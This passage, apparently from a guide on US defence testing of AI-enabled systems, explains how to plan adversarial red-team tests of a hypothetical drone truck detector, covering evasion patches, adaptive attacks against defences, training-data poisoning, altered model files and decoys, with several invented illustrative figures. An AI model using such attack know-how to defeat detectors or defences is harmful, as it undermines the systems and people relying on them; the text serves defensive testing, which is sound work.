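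This entry covers only whether adversarial tests must be repeated, not whether they are required in the first place. Elsewhere the manual requires test plans for adversarial tests and states that such tests must form part of both integrated testing (events that serve developmental and operational testers at once) and operational testing. The entry leaves a gap when a system changes after its adversarial test. If developers retrain the drone detector and the pathway does not require a second adversarial test, the programme will have new cooperative results for the retrained model but a mission effect measured on the old one. The AI manual partly covers this gap by requiring test plans to state how often developers retrain the models and what testing and validation each retraining requires.

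For cyberattack, the survivability manual is much more specific than the AI manual is for attacks on a model. It has useful answers to some of the questions that the AI manual leaves open:

- **Access.** The test plan must describe the attacker's starting position for each test. Testers have to try every starting position that applies, from no access at all to both physical and virtual access.
- **Freedom to search.** Test organisations must let a cyber team explore and follow up what it learns, within the limits of safety, law and the test plan.
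- **Effort.** The team reports each activity, successful or not, including the time spent at the keyboard, the tool used and the result.
- **Qualification.** Red teams that work on DoD's networks need certification from the National Security Agency.

An adversarial test of an AI model needs the first three of these as much as a test of a network does. The access conditions also apply to attacks on AI models. An enemy crew with a printed pattern has neither physical nor virtual access to the drone, so it corresponds to the manual's weakest attacker, yet it can still change what the camera sees. A technician who alters the training images corresponds to the strongest. Neither manual has an equivalent of the certification rule for people who attack AI models, and a team expert at breaking into networks may never have designed a pattern to fool a detector.

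Other requirements work poorly for AI models because they address faults in software. Scanning tools must at least look for the weaknesses recorded in the National Vulnerability Database, a public catalogue of known flaws in software and other products. Testers work out what to look for from a software bill of materials, which lists a program's components. A clean scan is therefore evidence about the software around the model, but hardly any evidence about the model itself. If a drone uses an outdated library to decode video, the scan should find it. The scan will not reveal that the drone's trained detector misses trucks under a certain pattern, because that weakness belongs to a particular set of trained parameters and nobody will have catalogued it.

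The reporting rules have the same bias. Testers must list vulnerabilities by the database's identifiers when these exist, score the severity of each and report the root cause of every successful attack. A programmer can trace a flaw in a video decoder to a faulty line of code, but for a pattern that hides trucks, the closest thing to a root cause may be something the detector learned from its training images, which testers may be unable to identify. The manual's more general requirement, that testers describe how each vulnerability affects the unit's effectiveness, is easier to apply. In the drone example, that effect would be the fall in mission success from 0.90 to 0.70.

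The survivability manual says little about attacks on AI. In a table of changing attack surfaces, the row on AI, machine learning and big data applications tells testers to "consider" adversarial attacks on AI and data, such as poisoning, and the system's susceptibility to altered analytics. Most other rows use firmer verbs, such as "evaluate" and "characterize". The manual also lists "AI-based threats" among the dangers that tests should include, but this phrase most naturally means enemy systems that use AI. A programme could satisfy that item by including an enemy drone swarm in its trial, without attacking its own AI.

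Adversarial tests must reflect the enemy's most likely and most dangerous courses of action, as validated from intelligence. Intelligence agencies may have no record of an enemy using printed patterns against this type of detector, so a programme could conclude that the attack is not yet a valid threat. Under the rules on risk assessment, however, assessors should consider categories or families of threats when details of a specific threat are missing. Visual patterns that deceive an image detector would be one such family. The assessment's output must include attack scenarios and recommendations for testing them.

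### Systems that fall outside the mandatory list

The requirement to attack an AI model applies only to systems that are subject to both the AI manual and live fire testing.

The AI manual concentrates on *supervised learning*, in which a model learns from examples that people have labelled, as the drone detector does. It excludes reinforcement learning, generative AI and other advanced types until test procedures for them mature. In reinforcement learning, a program improves by trial and error, guided by a reward. KataGo learned this way, and the Go experiments are some of the clearest evidence that such programs need adversarial testing. A military planning system trained by the same method would nevertheless be outside the manual.

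Generative AI, including language models, is also outside its scope. The text is not entirely consistent on this, because it includes an instruction to plan for hallucinations, a fault typical of generative models. A programme can follow that instruction as good practice, but the scope clause exempts generative AI from it.

The manual's requirements can apply to only part of a product. If the drone programme added a language model to turn confirmed detections into a written report, the requirements would still apply to the detector, because test planners must consider each model in a system as well as the models' combined results. They would not apply to the language model, even though an error in the report could mislead a commander as badly as the detector missing a truck.

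A system excluded from the AI manual is still subject to testing. The general instruction covers AI-enabled systems without excluding any type, and both it and the survivability manual apply to a system however its developers trained it. A unit using a language model would still undergo an operational test with realistic threats and, where applicable, a cyber red team. But the AI manual would not require that team to try evasion, poisoning or extraction against the model. The main AI-specific text that still applied would be the survivability manual's instruction to "consider" such attacks.

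It is harder to tell which systems require live fire testing. Under the general instruction, DoD's operations must depend critically on the system, and the system must be able to "degrade, disable, deceive, or destroy forces or missions". A missile or a jamming device plainly meets both conditions. It is unclear whether decision-support software, which sorts information or recommends actions to a person, also meets them.

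Whether the sentence covers a system depends on whose forces and missions it refers to. If it means only the enemy's, it does not cover software that recommends repair schedules for trucks, and arguably does not cover the drone detector either, because the detector only helps an operator to report what is there. If it also means one's own side, it could cover both, since a bad recommendation or a missed launcher can degrade the unit's own mission. The broader reading fits the purpose of survivability testing better, but the list of verbs reads like a description of weapons. Under the narrow reading, a programme could leave the mandatory attacks on AI out of its plan and still follow the rules.

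Section 4172 of Title 10 of the US Code also governs live fire testing, so a programme has to check the statute's definitions as well as the instruction's broader wording. It is safer to settle this point in writing at the start with the live fire organisations and, for programmes that the Director's office oversees, with that office too.

Programmes subject to live fire testing can seek a waiver of its most demanding part, a test of the complete system loaded for combat. The programme manager must estimate the cost of the full test and of an alternative, and explain why the full test is impractical. The Director of Operational Test and Evaluation decides whether the alternative is adequate, and the Secretary of Defense informs the congressional defence committees of the waiver. The alternative must combine tests of parts of the system with accredited simulation and, where appropriate, combat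 data. For an AI system, this could mean attacking the detector in a laboratory and using simulation to estimate how the resulting errors would affect the mission.

### Whether the rules leave a gap

US operational testing takes account of attacks on AI, because the rules connect it to adversarial security testing at several points. The instruction requires operational test agencies to judge effectiveness and suitability while giving "equal consideration" to survivability. One working team for the whole programme includes operational, developmental and live fire testers, users, intelligence staff, and experts in cyber security and AI. The survivability manual puts adversarial tests inside operational testing, where testers must use known and newly found weaknesses to try to degrade critical functions during a mission. The operational test agency must then combine the live fire organisations'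 findings into its own report on how attacks affect the unit.

The AI manual also requires testers to evaluate the consequences of potential errors and vulnerabilities whenever they test a complete system, whether or not live fire rules apply. In operational tests, they must examine the system's security and the user's ability to recognise and react to unexpected behaviour, such as a detector that reports nothing over a busy road.

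The table sets out what the rules require and how firmly.

| Test activity | Force of the requirement | Where it belongs |
|---|---|---|
| Out-of-distribution samples in the independent test set | Required | Operational and live fire testing |
| Tracking the model's performance under attack | Optional ("may include") | Operational and live fire testing |
| Test cases that account for malicious poisoning | Required | Operational and live fire test plans |
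| Counter-AI techniques, poisoning, interrogation, evasion and extraction | Required, with no stated strength | Live fire testing |
| Cooperative tests | Required, and repeated for each acquisition decision | Mainly live fire testing |
| Adversarial tests against a unit on a mission | Required, with repetition depending on the pathway | Integrated and operational testing |
| Attacks on AI in the survivability manual's list of attack surfaces | Advisory ("consider") | Planning of live fire and adversarial tests |

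A gap remains between the fourth and sixth rows. The AI manual requires attacks on the model but does not specify that they happen while a unit is on a mission. The survivability manual requires attacks on a unit during a mission, but its detailed provisions on non-kinetic attack concern networks and the electromagnetic spectrum. The drone programme could therefore have its live fire organisation attack the detector with printed patterns in a laboratory, and later have a cyber red team attack the drone's data link during the operational trial. Both teams would have done what their rules most clearly require, but neither would have tested the drone and its crew on a mission against a truck carrying the printed patterns.

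Testers would still have to explain how the detector's weakness affects the mission, because the survivability manual requires this for every identified vulnerability. They could estimate the effect by simulation or analysis. How close the estimate came to the true figure of 0.70 would depend on how well they had modelled the operator, who might give no weight to the absence of a detection or might rely on it completely. A programme can close the gap under the existing rules by listing attacks on the model among the threats in the adversarial test.

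Once a test has begun, any departure from the approved plan requires consultation with the commander of the operational test agency or with the live fire organisation. For programmes on the oversight list, the Director must also agree. This requirement protects statistical trials, where changing the conditions halfway through could distort the result. It fits less easily with adaptive attacks, in which the attackers use each result to choose their next attempt. The freedom that the survivability manual gives cyber teams suggests a way to accommodate both. The plan can fix the attackers' access, time and limits in advance and let them choose the individual attacks.

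### Developmental rules and changes under way

Rules for developmental testing come from a different part of the department. The office of the Under Secretary for Research and Engineering produced the Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025), which offers guidance, not binding rules. A newer manual on cyber testing during development, number 5000.103, is policy. *DoWM 5000.103 Cyber Development Test and Evaluation*, a web page on how the manual fits into a process for modernising defence systems, says it sets policy and procedures for evaluating a system's cybersecurity posture. Early cyber testing can protect the training data and the model file, but a system with an excellent cybersecurity posture may still contain a detector that a printed pattern can fool. A programme should therefore not accept a result under this manual as a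 substitute for attacks on the model.

DoD planned to revise its test policies in 2026, which may change the December 2024 documents, so anyone writing a test plan late that year should confirm which versions are in force. If the documents have been revised, the first passages to check are the exclusion of generative AI, the non-mandatory wording on attacks against the model, and the mandatory list under live fire testing.

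The department's AI strategy of January 2026 increased the pressure for speed by introducing a 30-day adoption target and a Barrier Removal Board. For a programme on the Director's oversight list, getting a test plan approved can take 30 days by itself. The final plan must reach the Director's office at least 30 calendar days before the test or the decision it supports, unless the parties agree on another schedule, and testing cannot begin until the Director has approved the plan.

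The mandatory attacks on AI are more exposed to such pressure than the full live fire test. Waiving the full test involves the Secretary of Defense and notice to Congress. The attacks on AI are listed in a departmental manual, and for programmes under oversight the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation can approve exceptions to that manual without involving the Secretary or notifying Congress.

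## Writing one test plan for both kinds of test

US rules require operational and adversarial tests but leave each programme to connect them. Planners can connect them in a single document by deciding, in order, who carries out the tests, what access the testers have to the system, and which attacks they try. The order matters because testers need machine-learning skills to make much use of access to a model, and they need that access to try some of the attacks.

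### Who takes part

A programme can organise its testers and attackers in three ways. One integrated team can plan and run both the operational trial and the attacks. Operational testers and attackers can instead work as separate teams that share one threat model and one set of mission data. Or the programme can hand the attacks on the model to an independent AI red team of outsiders who choose their own methods and do not report to the programme manager.

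| Arrangement | Independence | Skill | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| One integrated team | Weak, because the people who need the trial to finish on time also decide how long the attackers get | Testers and attackers learn from each other, but one or two AI specialists may have to cover everything | Lowest, with one staff and one set of flights |
| Two teams, shared threat model and data | Good, if the red team has its own reporting line | Each team keeps its speciality, and someone has to translate model errors into mission effect | Moderate, with shared flights but two staffs |
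| Independent AI red team | Strongest | Deep knowledge of attacks on models, but little of the mission | Highest for one programme, lower if several programmes share the team |

These ratings are based on reasoning about incentives and skills, not on a measured comparison. Under US rules, the operational test agency is independent of the programme and a joint working team already plans the tests, so the remaining choice is who attacks the model.

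In *From Firewalls to Frontiers*, Sinha, Grimes and colleagues (2025) argue that AI red teaming should develop as a branch of cyber red teaming. Both lead authors work at the Software Engineering Institute, a DoD-funded research centre at Carnegie Mellon University. They reason that an enemy looks for the easiest way into a system, whether through a trained model or ordinary software, so a team that examines only one of the two fails to imitate the enemy. Secure parts can also form a vulnerable system, and a system can be secure despite an insecure part, for example if the drone's detector is easy to fool but the operator reliably catches its mistakes.

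Sinha and colleagues also make a practical argument. Cyber red teams already have written rules of engagement, threat models built around particular opponents, procedures for disclosing weaknesses, and maintained tools, and Sinha and colleagues expect extending these to AI to be cheaper than building them again. They cite a review of 69 papers on cyber red teams and 99 on AI red teams. None of the cyber papers described an attack on an AI component. All the AI papers did, but none reported agreeing on the terms of the test beforehand, scanning the system, or exploiting its ordinary software. Military red teams rarely publish their work, so these papers may not reflect what they do.

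Others want to keep the specialists apart because they think AI differs in kind from other software. Sinha and colleagues describe this view but reject it. Its supporters propose separate centres for reporting AI vulnerabilities and separate reward schemes for finding them. They also warn that making AI red teaming follow cyber security practices would hold it back while the technology is changing quickly.

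Some of what Sinha and colleagues report supports this side. A small code change often fixes a flaw in ordinary software, but researchers have made little progress against evasion of image classifiers in over a decade of study. Most tools for attacking models are research code that their creators do not maintain. A cyber operator who borrows such a tool may run it without error and still produce a weak attack on the detector.

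The dispute therefore depends largely on how quickly a cyber team can learn to attack a model well. Until cyber teams can learn this quickly, a programme can merge the planning, the rules of engagement and the reporting, and leave attacks on the model to specialists. For the drone programme, this suggests using two teams, with a few machine-learning specialists attached to the cyber red team. If the specialists find that altering the model file is easier than fooling the detector, their colleagues on the red team can try to alter the file.

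Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta (2025), in *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming*, add that a red team should start before anyone builds the system, by asking whether the task needs AI and how an opponent might exploit it. They also want red teams to include people from varied backgrounds, some of whom know the field in which the system will work. A soldier who has spent years hiding vehicles from aircraft would be useful on the drone programme's red team.

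### Staff to run and oversee the tests

Staff shortages may determine the arrangement before planners can choose one. In May 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation to shrink from 94 people to 30 civilians and 15 service members, according to Defense One's *Hegseth halves staff of Pentagon's testing-oversight office* (2025). A defense official told DefenseScoop that the 94 were 82 civilians and 12 military staff. The order cut the total by 52% and the civilians by 63%. GAO's starting figure of 89 civilians is higher because it includes all authorised posts, some of which were presumably vacant.

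The office later regained some posts, but unevenly. According to the GAO table, its cyber assessment programme went from 10 civilian posts to 5 and then back up to 9, while its land and expeditionary warfare group went from 19 to 4 and then to 5. The cut did not remove the testers themselves, who work for the services. Former officials told Defense One that it might weaken the office's second opinions without affecting safety.

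In a report of October 2026, GAO examined a different group, the Responsible AI Division, which promotes DoD's principles for using AI. The division had filled only 3 of its 10 posts as of February 2026, according to Military Times' *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions* (2026). In April, 29 of the 64 efforts in the department's plan for responsible AI were incomplete. Officials told GAO they were unlikely to fill the vacancies during a reorganisation, although DoD agreed with the recommendation to address the division's staffing.

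Those seven vacancies are in oversight posts, so they do not measure a shortage of red-team members. GAO's survey of officials from ten AI projects is more useful to a test planner. Six said their teams had identified risks in operational use, and three did not know whether anyone would monitor the system after deployment, according to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026). DoD has more than 300 such projects, so ten answers cannot represent them all. But a planner who does not know whether a system will be monitored should not rely on monitoring to find its weaknesses.

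Evidence on the testers is older. When the Pentagon's central AI office was new, its test chief, Jon Elliott, said that test experts were always scarce and that people who also understood AI were very hard to find, as reported by Harper in *DOD faces workforce challenges for AI test and evaluation*. His remedies were to teach AI specialists how the military tests and to teach military testers how neural networks reach their decisions. DoD has also been slow to establish who belongs to its AI workforce. It planned to assign codes to the relevant jobs by September 2026, but a GAO recommendation to set a timeline for the remaining steps was still open in September 2025. Without these codes, the department can hardly count its AI testers. A programme that wants specialists should reserve them early, and sharing a small group with other programmes may be the only way to get them.

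### What each level of access lets a tester conclude

The plan must next specify how much the red team may know about the model. The most valuable information is the model's trained parameters (weights), followed by its training data and architecture (the layout of the network). An attacker who lacks the parameters can practise on a substitute model and hope that the attack also works on the real one.

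In *Operational Feasibility of Adversarial Attacks Against Artificial Intelligence*, a study by the research organisation RAND, Zhang, Hartnett and colleagues (2022) measured how much each item helps. They trained a simple classifier to sort small pictures into ten classes, and it got 73% of them right. They then attacked it five times with the same method, which changes every pixel slightly, and gave the attacker different knowledge each time.

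| What the attacker had | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|
| Parameters, training data and architecture | 8% |
| Training data and architecture | 10% |
| Architecture only | 15% |
| Training data only | 16% |
| None of these | 18% |

Withholding all this information from the attacker raised the model's accuracy under attack by only ten percentage points. When the researchers also blurred the attacker's own training pictures to imitate a different sensor, accuracy rose by another two points. They warn that results will vary and recommend that DoD repeat such measurements on its real models.

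To guard against stolen parameters, a developer can split the training data, train several models, use one and keep the others in reserve. Zhang and colleagues found that this made the models more vulnerable to an attacker with no inside knowledge. Models each trained on a third of the data scored 10–12% against such an attacker, compared with 18% for the model trained on all of it.

Access also determines what the red team's result means. For the drone detector, a success and a failure support different conclusions at each level.

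| Access given to the red team | If an attack succeeds | If every attack fails |
|---|---|---|
| Outputs only | An enemy who can put images to the detector and read its answers could do the same | The result does not cover an enemy who has the parameters |
| Training data or architecture | A leak of that material is enough to build a useful substitute | The substitute may have been poor |
| Trained parameters | The weakness exists, but an enemy might be unable to find it | This is the best evidence of resistance, if the team was skilled and adapted to the defences |
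| Permission to change a copy of the training data | Someone in the data supply could plant a fault | The fielded model may still contain a fault planted earlier |
| The complete drone, with its crew | The attack has a mission effect | The crew may have caught errors that another crew would miss |

An attacker who has the parameters can do everything an attacker without them can, so a red team short of time should start with full access. If its best attacks fail, attackers who have less access and are limited to the same kinds of change will probably fail too. If some succeed, the team reduces its access and repeats only those attacks, to find out how much an enemy would have to know. The team should still try at least one attack that uses only the system's outputs, because some defences disrupt only the calculations that attackers make from the parameters.

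### Contract terms and classified findings

Access to the developer's material depends on the contract. Besides the terms that DoD already tells test organisations to seek for checking performance, a red team needs:

- explicit permission to attack the model, including with automated queries
- the exact version that troops will use, with its filters and image processing
- every retrained version, for as long as the programme keeps the system
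- the right to pass attack images to the other test teams
- the same rights over any model that the supplier bought from someone else

Testers cannot assume they have permission. Sinha and colleagues point out that the usage policies of leading AI companies often do not protect people who test security in good faith. They recommend that the owner and the red team agree in writing on the scope, the threat model, the legal protection and who reports each vulnerability to whom.

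A supplier may refuse to hand over the parameters because they are its most valuable property. As a compromise, the red team can work on the supplier's premises while the test agency controls the computers and keeps the records. If the supplier allows only queries, the test can still go ahead, but the findings belong in the outputs-only row of the table, and the decision-maker should know that before approving the system. A refusal is also worth recording for later purchases. In *Artificial Intelligence Acquisitions* (2026), GAO urges agencies to collect and apply such lessons.

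The red team's copy of the model is itself a security risk. Zhang and colleagues advise the military to protect parameters and training data above all, and each copy in a test laboratory is one more that an enemy could steal. A printable pattern that defeats the detector is also a risk, because an enemy could use it as soon as it leaked.

Planners can limit the damage by separating the attack, the description of the weakness, and the mission effect, then deciding who needs each. The developer's engineers need some of the attack images to repair the model. Testers should hold back the rest to check the repair, as they do with the independent test set. Drone crews need to know what the screen shows when the detector is deceived, but they do not need the pattern. Commanders need the mission effect and the conditions under which it occurred.

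A good machine-learning specialist may also lack a security clearance. In that case, the specialist can develop the method on an unclassified substitute, and a cleared colleague can then run it on the real detector. Secure workspace may also be scarce. GAO asked whether the Director's office needs more of it to oversee classified programmes, and whether DoD should have its own store of digital test data instead of relying on a contractor's.

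### From a threat model to a ranked list

No red team can try every attack, so planners have to rank them. Zhang and colleagues suggest four questions for each AI system: whether an enemy wants to interfere with the mission, what it could plausibly do to the model's outputs, what resources that would take, and how the defender could respond and with what resources. Sinha and colleagues recommend describing particular opponents, with their goals, resources and habits, and updating the descriptions as intelligence comes in.

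For the drone detector, the opponent might be a supply unit that wants to move trucks and missile launchers through an area for several days without the drone's headquarters receiving a correct report. The unit knows that the drone uses AI, has a workshop and some money, and can ask a national laboratory for help. It may also have a captured drone.

The planners then list the points at which this opponent could affect the mission, from the scene in front of the camera to the data, the model file and the crew. A conventional cyber test would leave some of these out. The National Academies' *Test and Evaluation Challenges in Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems* (2023) recommends adding attacks on the AI component's availability, integrity, confidentiality and privacy. The planners can check their list against these four categories. For example, a team thinking only about hidden trucks could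 overlook an attack on availability that slows the detector until its results arrive too late.

Each attack gets three scores from 1 to 3, where a higher number makes it more urgent to test:

- **Mission effect** is 1 if the unit would still succeed in at least 0.80 of the missions in which the enemy uses the attack, 2 if it would succeed in 0.50 to 0.80, and 3 if it would succeed in fewer.
- **Access** is 3 if the enemy only has to change what the camera sees, 2 if it also needs the detector or a good imitation to practise on, and 1 if it has to get into the programme's data or computers.
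- **Cost** is 3 if an ordinary unit can afford the attack, 2 if it takes a specialist team, and 1 if it takes a long intelligence operation.

The planners multiply the three scores. All the figures here are invented. In a real programme, the mission effects would be rough estimates from simulation and experienced operators.

| Attack on the drone detector | Estimated success under attack | Mission effect | Access | Cost | Product |
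|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inflatable decoy trucks that use up the operator's time | 0.75 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 18 |
| A printed pattern designed to hide trucks from this detector | 0.70 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 8 |
| An altered model file, installed through a maintenance laptop | 0.40 | 3 | 1 | 2 | 6 |
| Training images with the marks removed from one type of launcher | 0.10 | 3 | 1 | 1 | 3 |

The last row shows why the estimate covers only missions in which the enemy uses the attack. If launchers of that type appeared in one mission in ten, average success over all missions would be 0.9 × 0.90 + 0.1 × 0.10 = 0.82, which still meets the requirement of 0.80. A planner who scored the average would give this attack the lowest mission effect, although the unit would almost never report the launchers.

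The products rank the attacks, but they are not probabilities, and an attack that scores 18 is not six times as dangerous as one that scores 3. Small differences between products mean little. If the altered model file turned out to be cheap, its product would rise from 6 to 9 and overtake the printed pattern's, so the planners should treat the two attacks as roughly equal. A large change in the facts, such as the enemy capturing a working drone, would matter more, because it would raise the pattern's access score to 3 and its product to 12.

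Multiplying the scores also puts rare but disastrous attacks at the bottom of the table. DoD's rules call for the enemy's most dangerous courses of action as well as the most likely ones, so the planners need to use the product to choose the likely attacks, here the decoys and the pattern, and the mission effect alone to choose the dangerous ones, here the altered file and the missing marks. Not all of the dangerous attacks need test flights. The cyber team can try to replace the model file on the ground, and an auditor can compare a sample of the training images with their marks. Majumdar and colleagues note that most AI experts fail to consider insiders, who are best placed to remove those marks.

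When two attacks tie for priority, testers can use repair time to decide which to test first. Zhang and colleagues estimate that developing a countermeasure takes days to weeks. Sending out a software update then takes hours, but training people takes weeks. An attack that only retrained crews can counter is therefore worth testing earlier.

### Whether the attacks are practical

The strongest objection to spending scarce test time on tailored attacks comes from the same RAND study. Zhang and colleagues concluded that many attacks designed to hide objects from military AI are infeasible in operations, because they require too much knowledge and are impractical to deliver. Cheaper methods that don't use AI often work better.

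They start with how an enemy would deliver an attack. To change the pixels directly, an enemy would have to break into the military's network, where it could do more damage in other ways. Otherwise, it has to change the object or the signal that the sensor picks up. In their trial with a drone and a Jeep, printed patches stopped working above about 100 feet, even though the designers knew everything about the models. They expect that a patch would have to be at least as big as a football field to work from the distances at which large surveillance aircraft operate. An enemy also cannot choose the viewing angle.

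Video gives the defender more chances to detect a vehicle. Zhang and colleagues calculate that even if a pattern fooled the detector in 99% of frames, the detector would still identify the vehicle once every 3.3 seconds on average, which is enough for good software to follow it. But neighbouring frames show the vehicle from almost the same angle, so the correct frames could come close together and leave long gaps without a detection.

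Their tests of radar and audio support the point about cheaper methods, with some reservations. Simulated metal reflectors placed on vehicles cut a radar model's detection score from 57% to 32%. Retraining brought it back to 56%, and even without retraining, a cluster of bright reflectors would draw attention to the place the enemy wanted to hide. But the retest used the same kind of reflector, and the Go programs also did well in retests against the attack they had trained on.

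In the audio test, a model recognised speakers correctly 82% of the time. A mathematically designed attack reduced this to 70%, while lowering the recording's sampling rate reduced it to 32%. The comparison favours the simple method, because the mathematical attack was designed to fool a different kind of model, one that transcribes speech. For audio, the researchers thought that tailored attacks might be approaching practical use.

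The study also recommends combining several sensors, since a printed patch does not fool radar. Its own case study shows that planners cannot assume a second sensor will help. An Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018 after its software reclassified her at least six times in 5.6 seconds and discarded her earlier track each time. A programme should test the sensors together before it lowers an attack's score because the system has a second sensor.

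For the drone detector, the objection is a good reason to lower the printed pattern's score if the drone flies high, but not if it flies low. It does not affect the other three attacks much. Zhang and colleagues studied only how to hide objects and left decoys to future work. They also did not cover how an enemy would deliver an attack digitally. *Surveying the Operational Cybersecurity and Supply Chain Threat Landscape* (2025) finds that, for an attacker with network access, cyberattacks on the AI part of a system are often more practical than mathematical ones. An intruder might also prefer to change the model file quietly rather than cause open destruction, because the unit would go on trusting the drone.

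### What opponents prepare to do

Since 2022, public evidence has grown that at least one major military plans to deceive its opponents' AI. According to Defense One's *To China's war planners, AI is just another thing to deceive* (2025), the People's Liberation Army (PLA), China's armed forces, trains troops to fight an enemy's models, which it calls counter-AI warfare. In May 2025, a series in the PLA's newspaper described three targets. Attacks on data feed the enemy false or corrupted information, for example by using coatings and emitters to make one vehicle resemble another to cameras, radar and heat sensors. Attacks on algorithms use specially prepared inputs to exploit weak points in the models. Attacks on computing power range from strikes on data centres to floods of electromagnetic noise. A 2024 study by PLA researchers also lists data pollution, backdoors and adversarial attacks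 on machine learning.

The army has practised some of this. In an exercise at its Zhurihe training ground, one side deceived the other's sensors and AI-assisted targeting by setting out decoy guns and imitating the signatures of units and troops. The other side revealed its guns' positions by firing at the decoys, and lost more than half its fire units. An air force drone regiment added real and false targets to its training in August 2023. Chinese companies sell equipment for the same purpose, including camouflage that works against radar, infrared and visual sensors, and full-size inflatable radar vehicles with remote-controlled moving parts.

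This evidence is good for judging what the PLA intends and weaker for judging what it can do. Articles and advertisements do not show that a method works against a particular detector, the explanation of the Zhurihe exercise came from the commander who won it, and Defense One reports Chinese sources second-hand. The PLA has reportedly practised using decoys and false signatures, which is close to what one would expect from RAND's argument, since these methods are cheap and need no knowledge of the model. The Defense One account describes adversarial attacks and backdoors only as doctrine and research.

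The evidence supports the top score for decoys in the drone programme's table. For the printed pattern and the missing marks, it shows that an enemy wants to interfere but does not change the access and cost scores. DoD's risk rules allow evidence of a family of threats when details of a specific threat are missing, so planners who have to justify including these attacks can cite the published doctrine.

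Chinese planners also pay attention to crews. The army's newspaper warned in April 2025 that commanders could become dependent on technology, and recommended deception scenarios in which they practise overruling a machine that is wrong. Defense One suggests giving US opposing forces deception equipment and including real and false targets in every major exercise. In the drone programme, the operational testers and the red team can share the same inflatable trucks. The operational testers would set them out as an enemy ordinarily would, to see whether a typical crew finishes its mission in time. On separate flights, the red team would move and modify them until it found the arrangement that delayed this detector and its crew the most.

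## Attacking the model before it is installed in the system

Test flights are expensive, so the red team starts in a laboratory, where it can attack a copy of the detector thousands of times a day. The team can test two attacks from the drone programme's ranked list at this stage. It can imitate the printed pattern by altering image files, and it can search the training images for missing marks. The decoys have to be tested later with a crew, because they work by wasting the crew's time.

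In US programmes, laboratory attacks mostly belong to developmental testing. The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025) gives several reasons why testers cannot easily generalise from particular tests of AI, including a model's sensitivity to small changes in its input, which evasion exploits, and its complex dependence on training data, which poisoning exploits. DoD's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO) separates attacks from other laboratory checks, according to the National Academies' *Testing, Evaluating, and Assessing Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Systems Under Operational Conditions* (2023), a summary of a 2022 workshop. The office used "robustness" for a model's response to natural changes and "resilience" for its response to adversarial action, so a supplier who calls a detector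 robust may mean only that it copes with natural changes such as weather.

### Fixing the attacker's knowledge and budget

The laboratory team has to turn the threat model's written description of the opponent into test settings. The team decides what the attacker knows, starting with full access to the trained parameters. It then limits which pixels the attacker may change and by how much, how many times the attacker may query the detector, and how much computing power it may use.

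The test team also needs to specify the attacker's goal, because the goal determines what the team counts. *A Survey and Evaluation of Adversarial Attacks in Object Detection* (Nguyen, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes attacks that make objects vanish, invent objects, mislabel objects, or slow the detector down. A team that counts only missed trucks, for example, would not record the effect of an attack that fills the operator's screen with nonexistent trucks.

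Allowing an attack too few queries can make a weak detector look strong. Nguyen and colleagues limited each attack to ten queries and compared how much the attacks lowered mean average precision (mAP), a common summary score for detectors that reflects both missed and false detections. One patch attack lowered the score by only 6.37%, while another type of attack lowered it by 56% on one detector and 60% on a second. The patch attack normally needs between 1,000 and 20,000 queries, so its small effect here is mainly due to the ten-query limit.

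The researchers chose ten queries because a defender would probably notice thousands. That makes sense for a model on a guarded network, but an enemy with a captured drone can query its detector in private. *The Attacker Moves Second* does not count a defence as secure if a cluster of ordinary graphics processors could overcome it in a day. This standard suits the drone programme better, since its opponent may have a captured drone and the help of a national laboratory.

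### Simple attacks first, then adaptive ones

The team first tests the detector with random noise of the same size as its planned attacks, as a control. If an attack does no more damage than the noise, the team has probably set it up badly. The team then runs a standard attack such as projected gradient descent. If that defeats the detector, the developers can start on a repair before the team spends weeks on harder attacks.

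HEART is a software library of attacks and defences for DoD test engineers. Its *DoD Tutorial* follows a fictional engineer who tests a drone's object detector. A standard attack cuts the detector's mean average precision (mAP) to 0.085. She then adds a defence that compresses each image to remove small pixel changes, and the mAP under attack rises to 0.274.

The example uses only five images, and HEART takes the detector's own output on the unaltered images as the correct answers, so the detector starts with a perfect score of 1. The attack is also weak, since it takes a single step one third the size of the permitted change. Above all, the engineer calculates the attack on the undefended detector, because the software cannot carry the calculation back through the compression. The score of 0.274 therefore reflects an attack by an enemy who does not know about the defence.

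The engineer next adapts her attack to the defence. Compression removes faint changes spread over the whole image but hardly affects a strong pattern in one place, so she switches to a patch, and some of the detections disappear. The tutorial gives no score for this attack. The switch also changes the perturbation budget, from altering every pixel slightly to altering a few pixels a lot, so the test is fair only if the threat model allows patches, as it clearly does for a truck crew with a printer.

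According to *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018), the attacker constructs an adaptive attack only after the developers have completely specified the defence, and starts again if they change it. The paper compares the final adaptive attack to scoring a model on its test data. A red team should therefore run this attack last, on the version that the programme intends to install.

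### Three measures and a worked example

Suppose the red team has 200 test images with one truck in each, and the detector includes a compression defence. Without any attack, the detector finds 180 trucks. The figures in the table are invented.

| Attack | Trucks found, of 200 | Recall under attack | Attack success rate | Attacker effort |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 180 | 0.90 | – | – |
| Random noise | 176 | 0.88 | 2% | None |
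| Standard attack that ignores the defence | 126 | 0.63 | 30% | 10 queries per image, half a day's work |
| Attack adapted to the defence | 60 | 0.30 | 67% | 500 queries per image, three weeks' work |
| Best attack on each image | 50 | 0.25 | 72% | All of the above |

*Accuracy under attack* is the share of attacked inputs that the model answers correctly. For a truck detector, the natural measure is recall, the share of trucks it finds. Under the adapted attack, the detector finds 60 of 200 trucks, a recall of 0.30. With only 200 trucks, chance could move that figure by about 0.06 in either direction.

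*Attack success rate* is the share of attempts that achieve the attacker's goal. Here the team counts only trucks that the detector finds without the attack, because it would miss the others anyway. The adapted attack hides 120 of these 180 trucks, or 67%. Dividing by all 200 trucks would give 60%, so a report has to state the denominator. It also has to define success, because each study does so differently, which is why Nguyen and colleagues left this measure out of their comparison.

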